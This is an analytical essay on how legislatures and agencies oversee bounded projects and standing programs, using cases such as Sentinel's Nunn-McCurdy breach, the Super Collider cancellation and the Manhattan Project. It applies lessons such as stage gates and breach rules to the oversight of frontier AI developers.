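# Oversight of Bounded Projects and Standing Programs, and What Carries Over to Frontier AI

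## What makes a technology effort bounded or standing

Governments and companies run large technology efforts in two broad forms. A bounded project, such as building a weapon, flying a crew to the Moon or digging a tunnel under a sea, is meant to reach a stated end state and then stop. A standing program, such as a national laboratory, a permanent army or public agricultural research, has a continuing mission and no end state, and it goes on until someone acts to stop it. Oversight means finding out what is going on in an effort and changing it if necessary. The people who do this pay for the effort, authorize it or answer for it to the public, and they may sit in a legislature, a ministry, a regulator or a company's boardroom.

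Bounded projects and standing programs call for different oversight tools. Someone overseeing a tunnel can ask how far the builders are from finishing and how much they have overspent, but it isn't useful to ask when a national laboratory will be done. The difference now matters in practice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, because anyone who wants to borrow a mechanism from an older field has to know which kind of effort it suits.

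### Four tests

Officials use the words "project" and "program" loosely, so the name of an effort settles little. Four tests sort most cases.

A bounded effort has an end state, meaning an observable condition that counts as the work being finished. Landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home qualifies because an outsider could check whether it had happened. "Leadership in space" does not, since however much work is done, more could still be needed.

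One distinguishing feature is a fixed baseline, the approved cost, schedule and performance against which overseers measure a project. A yearly budget is not a baseline because it sets no total for the whole effort. A laboratory can spend exactly its allotment for forty years without anyone learning whether it is ahead or behind.

The reversion outcome is what happens to an effort if nobody makes a decision about it, and it can matter more than anyone's opinion of the effort. Suppose a legislature of a hundred members needs fifty-one votes to pass anything. Forty want an effort to continue, thirty-five want it to stop, and the rest do not care enough to vote. Neither side has enough votes, so the default determines whether the effort continues. A sunset clause, which ends a law or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it, changes the default from continuing to ending. Money and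 legal authority can also have different defaults. A laboratory may keep its charter but lose its budget, so an overseer has to work out both defaults.

One way to tell a bounded effort from a standing one is whether its founders expect the organization to outlive the work. In *A theory of the temporary organization*, Lundin and Söderholm (1995) observed that mainstream organization theory assumed that organizations are or should be permanent, and suggested that the idea of the firm as an eternal entity may have come in with industrialism. They describe a temporary organization by its limited time, its task, the team that forms around the task, and the transition it is meant to bring about. Sydow, Lundin and colleagues (2025), in *The theory of temporary organization three decades later*, still treat those four dimensions as the common reference point for research on managing projects.

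Turner and Müller (2003), in *On the nature of the project as a temporary organization*, build on the same idea. They define a project as a temporary organization to which a parent organization gives resources for a unique, novel and passing piece of work that should bring about beneficial change. They wanted a fuller definition than the older ones, because one of those would count making a cup of tea as a project. They also report earlier work by Turner and Anne Keegan, which concluded that organizations should not run everything as projects because routine work costs more to coordinate that way. Project work calls for flexible, staged processes that aim at a goal, while routine work calls for stable, continuous ones.

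Survival therefore means different things for projects and standing programs. Turner and Müller reject, for projects, the view that longevity is the only measure of an organization's efficiency. A laboratory that has lasted fifty years may have justified its funding, but overseers should probably ask why a project office still exists ten years after its deadline.

A fair objection to this account comes from APM's *Three domains of project organising*, a research summary from the British association for project managers. It argues that relatively permanent organizations do most project work, and that the belief that this work is temporary has held research back. Shipyards and construction firms are examples. The objection weakens the fourth test if one applies the test to the whole firm. It weakens the test much less if one applies it to a unit that exists only because of the job, such as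 the team for one ship, which breaks up after the ship leaves even though the yard stays open.

### End states, end dates and programs made of projects

An end date can arrive before or after the work is finished, so an overseer who has only a date knows when to decide but has no criterion to check the decision against. If the overseer has only an end state, they know what to look for but may wait a very long time to see it.

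Large programs made of many small projects cause a different confusion, because each project looks bounded. Turner and Müller distinguish a programme from a portfolio. A programme is a group of projects managed together for a larger strategic objective, and it ends when its last project does. A portfolio is a group of projects that share staff and money, and it can be permanent even as individual projects come and go. Despite its name, a standing program is therefore more like their portfolio, and finishing every project in it on time and on budget would not bring it closer to an end.

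### Three hard cases

Each destroyer in the US Navy's Arleigh Burke class is a bounded project that has a price (about $2.7 billion) and ends at delivery. The class as a whole is a standing program, with no final number of ships and no final design. The program began in the late 1970s with the limited aim of replacing older ships due to retire in the 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2025), the Navy bought the first ship in fiscal year 1985 and had bought 97 by the end of fiscal 2025, in three successive major versions of the design.

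The reversion outcome is harder to determine. On paper, no new ship starts if Congress votes no money, but multiyear contracts cover four or five years of purchases at a time, and a 2021 law barred the Navy from departing from its 2016 requirements for large surface warships until it certified that it could cope with fewer of the newest destroyers. The Navy did stop buying the class from fiscal 2006 to 2009, when it bought three Zumwalt-class ships instead, but it then abandoned further Zumwalts and went back to the older class. Army Recognition's *US Navy awards Bath Iron Works contract* (2026) reports another order in May 2026. Navy plans have put the first purchase of a successor in the early 2030s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG(X) Next-Generation Destroyer Program* (2026).

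The International Space Station's end date keeps moving. In November 2021, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the International Space Station* (2021) gave 2024 as the planned retirement year and called an extension to 2030 likely, and that extension was later made. A 2026 Senate bill would move the limit to September 30, 2032, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act*. On December 8, 2026, House and Senate committees agreed on a bill extending operations through 2032, but it had not yet been voted on, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *NASA Authorization Act of 2026 Ensures U.S. Will Remain Global Leader* (2026).

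The International Space Station's retirement date keeps moving because its mission has no end state. US policy calls for an uninterrupted capability for human spaceflight in low Earth orbit, so NASA wants replacements in place before it brings the station down. NASA and its partners designed and tested the station for 15 years of operation, and crews have now worked aboard for more than 25. In 2027 NASA must decide whether to launch the vehicle that will steer the station into the ocean or to extend operations again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had not written down how it would make that decision or which factors it would consider. NASA accepted GAO's recommendation to do so.

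Doing nothing is a poor option here for physical reasons. The station needs at least three crew members and four or five cargo flights a year, and the longer it flies without a crew, the more likely it is to lose a critical function and fall out of control. Even stopping by default would require years of preparation and a working spacecraft.

The companies building replacements for the International Space Station disagree about whether it should have a fixed retirement date. Two of them told Congress in 2024 that a fixed date matters because their investors plan around it. Max Haot, who heads Vast, another builder, doesn't want one, according to heise online's *NASA under pressure over private space station, ISS operation may last longer*. He thinks the station's retirement should depend on when private stations are operating. That would replace an end date with an end condition, and a late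 contractor could then prolong the station's life.

Operation Warp Speed, the US crash program for COVID-19 vaccines, comes closest to a pure bounded project. The Department of Health and Human Services fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gave the goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the initial doses available by January 2021. GAO (2021) reported that the program had not yet met its production goal. Craven (2021), in *GAO: COVID-19 vaccine production falls short of January 2021 goal*, treated January as the deadline for all 300 million doses and counted 63.7 million released by the end of that month. Even a one-sentence goal therefore left room to disagree about the outcome. Under the department's wording, the program had met its date but not yet reached its end state, while under Craven's reading it had failed.

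Hall and Packard (2022), two officials who served in the joint group that ran Operation Warp Speed, call the program a twenty-first century Manhattan Project in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*. The program made enough vaccine available for every eligible person in the country, GAO found, and the group had dissolved by December 31, 2021, as the health and defense departments had agreed that April. Some of its work continued and went to the health department, a permanent body, which lacked strategies for meeting the workforce needs that came with it, according to GAO (2022).

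### What the overseer does not know

In both bounded and standing efforts, the people doing the work know more about it than the people answerable for it. Economists call those who delegate work principals and those who do it agents. In Turner and Müller's account of projects, the principal creates the project and appoints a manager, who is closer to the work, soon knows more about it, and gains power as a result. The principal then struggles to question the manager's decisions and cannot be sure that the manager wants the same things. To regain some control, the principal adds a second layer of supervision above the project, incentives that reward the right outcome, and several overlapping channels of information, so that no single person controls what the principal learns.

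They argue that the problem is worse in temporary organizations, because a project may be over before anyone discovers what its manager did, whereas a manager in a permanent organization can still lose their job. This argument is based on incentives, not measurement, but it is plausible, and it gives standing programs the advantage that overseers can watch the same people for years. The disadvantage is that career staff in a standing program can build up decades of knowledge that no newly elected legislator shares.

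Scholars of government disagree about how much this gap matters. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that expert officials will use what they know to mislead legislators, and concludes that delegating a decision is the same as abdicating it. The other points to how much oversight legislatures carry out and assumes that it is sufficient. The main question between them is whether an overseer can learn anything from oversight, which depends on how the information arrives.

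McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave the two main routes the names still used today. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative to look for problems. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarms, which take little of legislators' time and direct them to problems that somebody cares about, and that critics were wrong to say it had neglected oversight.

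This description of Congress is contested. Committees also do a great deal of oversight that no particular complaint prompted, which we would not expect if Congress simply preferred to respond to alarms. But LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, discussing a study by Elaine Kamarck, describes Congress as becoming less willing to do routine monitoring. Both could be true, since a legislature can hold many hearings and still look ahead for problems less than it used to.

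In technology, patrols and alarms fail under different conditions. Patrols take expertise and time, and inspectors see only what they sample. Alarms work only if someone outside can notice the harm, recognize where it came from and reach a person with power to act. Patients can report a faulty implant, but hardly anyone outside a weapons laboratory is in a position to report a faulty experiment. A stage gate, a decision point that work may not pass without approval, is in effect a patrol that can stop the work. Stage gates fit bounded projects well because these have natural points at which to stop and inspect, while in a standing program somebody has to choose those points.

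### What frontier AI developers do

A frontier AI developer works in a cycle. Its engineers train a model on large amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They test what it can do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Staff often use the model before customers do, partly to write code and run experiments for later models. The company then releases it, adjusts its safeguards and behavior as problems turn up, and brings out updated versions, usually while the next model is already in training. Each training run has a budget and an end, but the cycle continues, so the same work can seem bounded to someone who looks at one run and standing to someone who looks at the company. Customer complaints cover only part of the cycle, because customers can't report problems with a model that only the developer's staff have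 seen.

Overseers have a fairly long list of mechanisms to choose from, most of them older than AI.

| Mechanism | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | How far has the project moved from the cost, schedule and performance its overseers approved? |
| Stage gate | Is the evidence good enough to let the next phase begin? |
| Breach rule | Has the project slipped far enough to force a report, a review or a decision on ending it? |
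| Closure and handover | Who takes the staff, equipment and leftover duties when the work ends? |
| Appropriation | Will the legislature pay for another period? |
| Reauthorization | Should the legal authority continue, and on what terms? |
| Institutional review | Does the organization do its job well, and is the job still worth doing? |
| Sunset clause | Would legislators vote to keep this law, power or agency if it were about to end? |
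| Resident inspector | What happens on site between scheduled reviews? |
| Monitoring after release | What has gone wrong in use that testing missed? |
| Capability threshold | Is the model now able enough to require stronger safeguards or a halt? |
| Recurring risk report | How dangerous does the developer think its models are now, and on what evidence? |
| Pre-release review | Should this model reach the public yet? |

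## How bounded projects are overseen: baselines, stage gates and breach rules

Overseers approve a project's baseline at a stage gate, and if the project later breaches that baseline, the breach rule sends it back to them. US weapons programs have an especially elaborate version of this system, and their breach rule dates from 1982, so there is a long record to judge it by.

### The three defense milestones

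A large US weapons program goes through three phases, and a senior official called the milestone decision authority must approve the start of each. For the most expensive or technically complex programs, that official is usually the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

Milestone A begins the phase in which engineers find out whether the technology is ready. Before it, the military service that wants the weapon has to describe the need and compare ways of meeting it, with rough costs for each. Approval releases money for prototypes and early designs, sometimes from competing companies. Canceling the program at this stage costs little because nobody has promised a finished weapon yet.

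Milestone B begins engineering and manufacturing development, in which the contractor designs the weapon that the factory will build. The service must present a preliminary design, technology that has already worked in close to real conditions, a cost estimate from analysts outside the program office, and a budget plan with enough funding. The department then commits to full development and adopts the baseline. This gate matters most because delays and cost overruns can be measured definitively only after the baseline is set.

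Milestone C begins production. The evidence is mostly test results from near-final hardware, plus signs that the factory can make it repeatedly. The department first commits to a small batch, then decides on full production after military crews have tried the weapon in realistic conditions.

Officials can approve a program too early. The Congressional Research Service reports that RAND researchers compared Air Force programs that had extreme cost growth with those that had the least, and found in 2017 that the worst performers had typically received Milestone B approval prematurely. GAO's latest annual review of weapons programs still linked late deliveries to immature technology, according to Bennet (2026) in *GAO Report*. When a program passes Milestone B with half-working technology, its baseline is a guess, and a later overrun reflects errors in that guess as much as how well the program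 was managed.

Congress approves funding every year but doesn't vote at any of these gates. It also receives reports on each major program's cost, schedule and performance. These reports are normally annual, but a cost increase of 15% or a six-month slip in a major milestone during a quarter triggers an extra one.

### NASA's decision points and the 70% rule

NASA uses a similar sequence of "key decision points", lettered A to F. An independent board reviews the project before each major decision, and for the largest projects the agency's associate administrator decides. At key decision point C, which roughly corresponds to Milestone B, NASA commits to a cost and a launch date, and the project moves from planning to building.

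NASA is more explicit than the Pentagon about uncertainty at this point. Since 2009, its policy has generally been to set the commitment for larger projects at a 70% joint cost and schedule confidence level, meaning a 70% chance of finishing both within the stated cost and by the stated date. Analysts model the schedule, attach costs and risks to each task, and run the model thousands of times. The confidence level is the share of runs that meet both targets.

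Because the test is joint, it is harder to meet than it sounds. If a project had an 80% chance of meeting its cost target and an independent 80% chance of meeting its date, it would have only a 64% chance of meeting both. In practice, late projects also tend to run over cost, so the true figure would fall between 64% and 80%. Even if a 70% estimate is perfectly calibrated, three projects in ten will miss at least one target, and the model can include only risks that somebody thought of.

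### The Nunn-McCurdy breach rule

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982. It applies only to major programs and uses two measures of unit cost, not total cost. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* defines program acquisition unit cost as total spending on development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units, and procurement unit cost as procurement spending alone divided by that number. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* excludes inflation from the cost growth percentages.

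| Breach | Increase over current baseline | Increase over original baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

A program is in breach if its cost growth reaches either figure in a table row. The table has a column for the original baseline because officials can revise a baseline. Suppose a missile's original baseline is $100 million per unit, the department resets it to $130 million, and the cost then climbs to $155 million. That is only 19% over the current baseline but 55% over the original, so the breach is critical.

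A program can breach its unit cost limit because the department orders fewer units. Suppose a program spends $10 billion on development and buys 100 aircraft at $100 million each, which comes to $200 million per aircraft with development included. If the department cuts the order to 60, the development cost is spread over fewer aircraft and the unit cost rises to about $267 million. That 33% increase is a critical breach, even though neither the development cost nor the price of each aircraft has risen. The Congressional Research Service lists smaller orders as a direct cause of some breaches.

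Under the U.S. Code, the program manager must report unit costs to the service's acquisition chief within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and immediately if there is reasonable cause to suspect a breach. If the acquisition chief confirms the breach, the department must notify Congress within 45 days. A significant breach has few consequences beyond a detailed report.

For a critical breach, the secretary of defense must find the root cause and estimate what it would cost to finish the program unchanged, to finish it with reduced requirements, or to buy something else. The secretary must also work out which other programs would lose money. After that the secretary has to terminate the program unless, within 60 days of the due date of the breach report, Congress receives a written certification. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* reproduces the statute, which requires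 the certification to make five findings:

- The program is essential to national security.
- No alternative would provide acceptable capability for less.
- The Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new estimate reasonable.
- The program matters more than the ones that will lose money to it.
- Its managers can keep costs under control.

The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* bars the department from committing funds to major contracts under the program until Congress has had the report and the certification for 30 days of continuous session.

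On paper, then, the reversion outcome is termination. But the defense secretary, who can prevent it, runs the department that wanted the weapon, and all five findings are matters of judgment. It is hard to imagine a secretary finding, for example, that a nuclear missile is not essential to national security.

NASA's rule is stricter, at least on its face. If a project's development cost grows more than 30% over its baseline, NASA must stop spending on it after 18 months unless Congress passes a law to continue it, so the agency's head cannot keep it going alone. But a later appropriation for the project counts as such a law.

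### Recent changes to the rule

The last two defense authorization acts changed the provisions around the rule but kept the presumption of termination. The act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, required the department to apply the same cost thresholds and critical-breach procedures to highly sensitive classified programs that had not previously been subject to them.

The act for fiscal year 2026, from December 2025, changed the rules more. The secretary no longer has to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, when reassessing a program in critical breach. In the finding on alternatives, a cheaper alternative used to count only if it met the official joint military requirement, but now it only has to offer acceptable capability. This should make certification harder because more alternatives qualify, but it could also make it easier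 because the secretary has more room to decide what "acceptable" means.

The 2026 act also raised the size at which a program counts as major. The research and development floor rose from $300 million in 1990 dollars (about $525 million in 2020 dollars) to $1 billion in 2024 dollars, according to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. Some programs will presumably escape the breach rule. But the act also created portfolio acquisition executives, who each manage a group of related programs and can modify or end development work that runs into significant cost growth, delays or technical trouble, as Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* explains. If they use that power, bad programs could end before reaching a critical breach. Congress seems unsure that they will, since the Senate's summary of its fiscal 2027 bill promised accountability measures for carrying out the 2026 reforms,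 according to War on the Rocks.

### Sentinel

The best current test of the rule is the LGM-35A Sentinel, the intercontinental ballistic missile planned to replace the Minuteman III. Sentinel passed Milestone B in September 2020. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's unit cost had grown by at least 37%, well past the critical threshold.

The review found that the overrun was even larger. In July 2024 the Defense Department put the cost of a modified program at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. It still certified Sentinel because it judged that the missile was essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. It also withdrew the Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program. Most of the growth came from the ground works rather than the missile. Switching to Sentinel involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states (Scanlon,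 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*).

The restructuring has been substantial. The Air Force originally planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but later concluded that it would need new ones. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, October 2026) reported that it might have to buy land for 120 of them. Engineering work also continued. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the program stacked a complete inert missile upright in September and that its first flight test is due in 2027.

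Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reported that a new Milestone B decision was due by the end of 2026 and that the missile was expected to enter service in the early 2030s. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were still not ready as the decision approached. On December 5, an official said the new approval was near, according to Wolfe (2026) in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*.

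The breach rule exposed a bad estimate and forced a redesign. But it also left one of the country's largest weapons programs running for more than two years without a renewed Milestone B approval, even though the rule is meant to hold programs to a baseline.

### Breaches and terminations

The Defense Department counted 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is an average of 2.4 a year, down from 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997. Better management after a 2009 reform may explain some of the drop, though several very large programs have yet to go through their expensive phases.

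Terminations are much rarer. The Pentagon ended the Navy Area missile defense program in 2001, the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 and a vehicle-mounted radio, the Ground Mobile Radio, in 2011, each after a critical breach. All three came before the decade with 12 critical breaches, and the Congressional Research Service does not match those 12 to their outcomes. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that the mechanism isn't working and that breaches rarely lead to cancellation. Another fact sheet, *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, adds that the law is reactive, since Congress hears of cost growth only after it has happened.

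A low number of terminations doesn't prove that the rule fails. Managers might control costs to avoid a breach, and a review can save a worthwhile program. But managers can also avoid a breach by padding the baseline, and outsiders can't easily tell padding from cost control.

### What a gate is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on the willingness to stop a project. Suppose the first phase costs 100 and finishing costs another 200. The result will be worth 500 with probability 0.4 and 50 otherwise, and the first phase reveals which.

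Without a gate, the overseer pays 300 whatever happens. The result is worth 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 50 = 230 on average, so the project has an expected value of −70 and is not worth starting.

With a gate after the first phase, the overseer finishes the project only if it turns out to be good. That brings in 500 − 200 = 300 with probability 0.4, or 120 on average. Subtracting the 100 spent on the first phase leaves an expected value of +20, so the project is now worth starting.

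This assumes that the overseer always stops a bad project. Suppose it happens only with probability *q*. Each stop saves 150, because finishing would have cost 200 for a result worth 50, and the project is bad 60% of the time. The expected value is therefore

−70 + 0.6 × 150 × *q* = −70 + 90*q*.

This is positive only when *q* is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Once the project is under way, a gate with a lower *q* is still better than no gate. But it does not make the project worth starting, and it may do harm if legislators approve the project because they believe the gate will protect them.

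Overseers can also stop good projects by mistake. If they do so with probability *r*, the expected value falls by another 120*r*. Even if they catch every bad project, the arrangement stops being worthwhile once they also stop one good project in six. This is one reason overseers need good evidence at the gate, as well as the willingness to stop a project.

The Pentagon's record can't be compared directly with these numbers, because a program can breach and still be worth finishing. As a rough illustration, if 60% of the 12 critically breached programs had been bad, an overseer with *q* at 0.78 would have terminated five or six of them. The Pentagon appears to have terminated far fewer.

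The timing of checks also matters. Suppose nobody checks until the contractor has spent 160 of the 200. Finishing then costs 40 and brings in 50 even in the bad case, so it makes sense to finish a project that should have been cancelled much earlier. People who want a project to survive therefore have a reason to spend quickly. From 2012 to 2021, more than half of the Nunn-McCurdy breaches came after Milestone C, in the production phase. Some of those resulted from smaller orders, but the rest were warnings that came after much of the development money had been spent.

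### How often large projects meet their targets

Cost overruns are common outside weapons programs too. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, examined 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded estimates in almost nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in 70 years.

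His later database has more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, not all of them huge. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that 48% met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% met budget, schedule and promised benefits. Solar farms went over budget by 1% on average, wind farms by 13% and nuclear power stations by 120%. Builders of solar farms install the same panel thousands of times, so their baseline rests on much more experience than the baseline for a one-off project.

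Researchers agree much more about the overruns than about their causes. One explanation is that planners are optimistic. They imagine the project going well and forget how similar ones went. Another is that promoters deliberately lower the estimate to get approval. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his colleagues favored the second explanation. They reasoned that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates and should shrink as forecasters learn, and neither had happened.

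Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau, in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), showed that overruns do not by themselves prove that estimates were dishonest or biased. Suppose ten tunnels would each cost 100, and honest estimates for them are scattered between 80 and 120. If the ministry builds only the tunnels with estimates below 90, every one will overrun, even though nobody lied and the estimates were right on average. Choosing projects because they look cheap also explains why overruns persist, since learning does not help much if the ministry keeps picking the lowest estimates.

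Researchers also disagree about which cases and starting points to use. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), attacked the sample behind the 2002 figures and the habit of measuring from an early estimate, made before the scope of the work had settled. Overruns look much smaller when measured from the signing of the contract. Flyvbjerg answers that they should be measured from the decision to build, because that is when someone chose the project based on the estimate. That estimate is the right baseline for judging the people who approved the project, while the contract price is fairer to the builder.

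These explanations call for different remedies. An overseer can counter optimism by comparing the estimate with what similar projects cost. To counter strategic understatement, the estimate should come from someone who gains nothing from approval. Selection is harder to deal with because it affects even honest and careful estimates, so the overseer has to add a margin to the estimate for whichever project looks best. All three probably affect most large projects, though nobody has established in what proportions.

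### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider shows that governments can stop a large project after construction has begun, though no stage gate or breach rule stopped this one. The collider was a particle accelerator in a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $5.9 billion in 1989 to $8.25 billion in 1991 and more than $11 billion by 1993. The Department of Energy, which ran the project, reviewed it repeatedly and kept going.

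The House of Representatives voted to end the funding in 1992, and the Senate restored it. In June 1993 the House again voted to end it, by 280 to 150, and the Senate again restored it. On October 19 the House rejected the compromise by 282 to 143, and this time the Senate gave way. Congress left $640 million to close the project down. By then the government had spent about $2 billion, and crews had bored more than 14 miles of tunnel.

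Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, in *Tunnel Visions* (2015), attribute the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider to several causes. Foreign governments had not provided the money that the plan assumed, physicists and engineers from the defense industry clashed over how to manage the work, and a new Congress wanted to cut the deficit. Stopping was also easier than it would have been later, because most of the money had not yet been spent.

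The collider needed both chambers of Congress to approve new money every year, whereas Sentinel, under Nunn-McCurdy, needed a certification from the department that was buying it. The annual vote made the threat of cancellation real, but it didn't make the decision careful. The day before its June vote on the collider, the House voted 216 to 215 to keep funding the space station, which had also gone far over its early estimates. A budget vote measures a coalition's strength at one moment, and legislators don't have to state what evidence would have changed their minds.

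### What a gate presupposes

A stage gate needs a stable objective. Apollo's was to land on the Moon, and reviewers could check any design against it. Sentinel's objective stayed the same for the missile, but the ground works changed so much that the 2020 baseline described a different project. If users keep asking for new features, as they do with most software, there may be no final design to approve.

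The overseer must also be able to measure the baseline. Cost per missile is fairly easy to define, but it can jump because of a smaller order. Safety and scientific value are much harder to define. When a gate depends on such qualities, as with the capability thresholds that frontier AI developers set for their models, someone has to choose a test as a proxy for them, and the people doing the work usually understand that test best.

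Finally, the people running the project have to believe that the overseer might stop it. The overseer therefore needs an acceptable fallback as well as the formal power to cancel. If Sentinel ended, the Air Force would have to keep the Minuteman III, first deployed in 1970, in service even longer, and GAO has already warned of the risks of extending its life. No other program depended on the collider. Its cancellation was a serious loss to physicists and Texas, but most members of Congress could accept it.

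## How bounded projects end, and how some become permanent institutions

Congress closed the Super Collider with its tunnel unfinished. When a project does reach its end state, the organization that did the work still has staff, laboratories and contracts, and someone has to decide whether to close it and, if it stays open, who will oversee it. Four American projects handled this differently: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, and the Human Genome Project.

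### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. From September 1942, a Military Policy Committee supervised it. The committee's three members were a general, an admiral and Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of civilian war research.

Congress had almost no part in the Manhattan Project. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Vannevar Bush warning President Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy. The early money therefore came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Later, officials hid the requests in other agencies' budgets and four committee chairmen approved them, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of how Congress oversaw atomic energy. Officials turned away other members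 who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman.

In 1942 Vannevar Bush guessed that the atomic bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, and at its peak in 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. A fivefold overrun would have triggered any modern breach rule, but hardly anyone outside the project knew there was an estimate. Wellerstein argues that secrecy shaped the Manhattan Project more than anything else did, though people who call for a new one, lately for AI, usually mean a large and urgent effort.

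The project's goal was always a working bomb, but the reason for wanting one changed. The project began because scientists feared that Germany would get a bomb first, and they thought of an American bomb as a deterrent. The people in charge later came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. In 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion about using the bomb on Japan,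 but senior officials never took their proposals seriously.

An end state describes a product, so an overseer cannot use it to judge whether the reason for making the product still holds. Nobody had to approve the Manhattan Project again after the German threat had gone. A stage gate might not have changed the decision, since the war with Japan was a strong reason to continue, but the people in charge would have had to state that reason.

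They also planned little for what would come afterward. In May 1945 the secretary of war appointed an Interim Committee to consider the end of the war. According to Wellerstein, it spent most of its effort on publicity after Hiroshima and on a bill that Congress soon rejected. The country came out of the war without a coherent atomic policy, and its weapons program languished until the late 1940s.

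### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The army backed the rejected bill, which was named May-Johnson after its sponsors. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress concluded that it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman, by then president, also objected that the bill limited his power to remove the officials who would run atomic energy, and he privately withdrew his support.

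The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's bombs, factories, patents and contracts at the start of 1947. It could keep the project's employees at work while the FBI investigated them. It also had to report to Congress every January and July.

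The act also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. All bills on atomic energy went to this committee, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The joint committee averaged about 20 staff when most committees could have no more than ten.

By most accounts, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. It was fairly passive until 1949, then began pressing the Atomic Energy Commission to expand its programs. The Congressional Research Service cites an observer who credits the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. From 1951, the commission had to submit some decisions to the committee and wait a set period before acting on them, which gave members a chance to block them.

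The committee had largely solved the problem of overseers knowing less than the people doing the work. But its members, like the agency they oversaw, wanted more nuclear technology. They also kept the information to themselves. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

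By then, critics were complaining that the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A 1974 law split it into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research agency. The research agency's successors still oversee the weapons laboratories. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977, a year after the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry.

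### Apollo

Apollo had a deadline and a clearer end state than almost any other government project. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely by the end of the decade. NASA, which was three years old, ran the work, and Congress approved the funding each year.

James Webb, NASA's administrator, did not expect the enthusiasm of 1961 to last. Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* describes how Webb used it to build a lasting coalition. By the end of that year, NASA had awarded most of the biggest contracts and chosen Houston for its new spacecraft center. There were technical arguments for Houston, but it was also the home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. The Moon program eventually involved 400,000 people in government, industry and universities.

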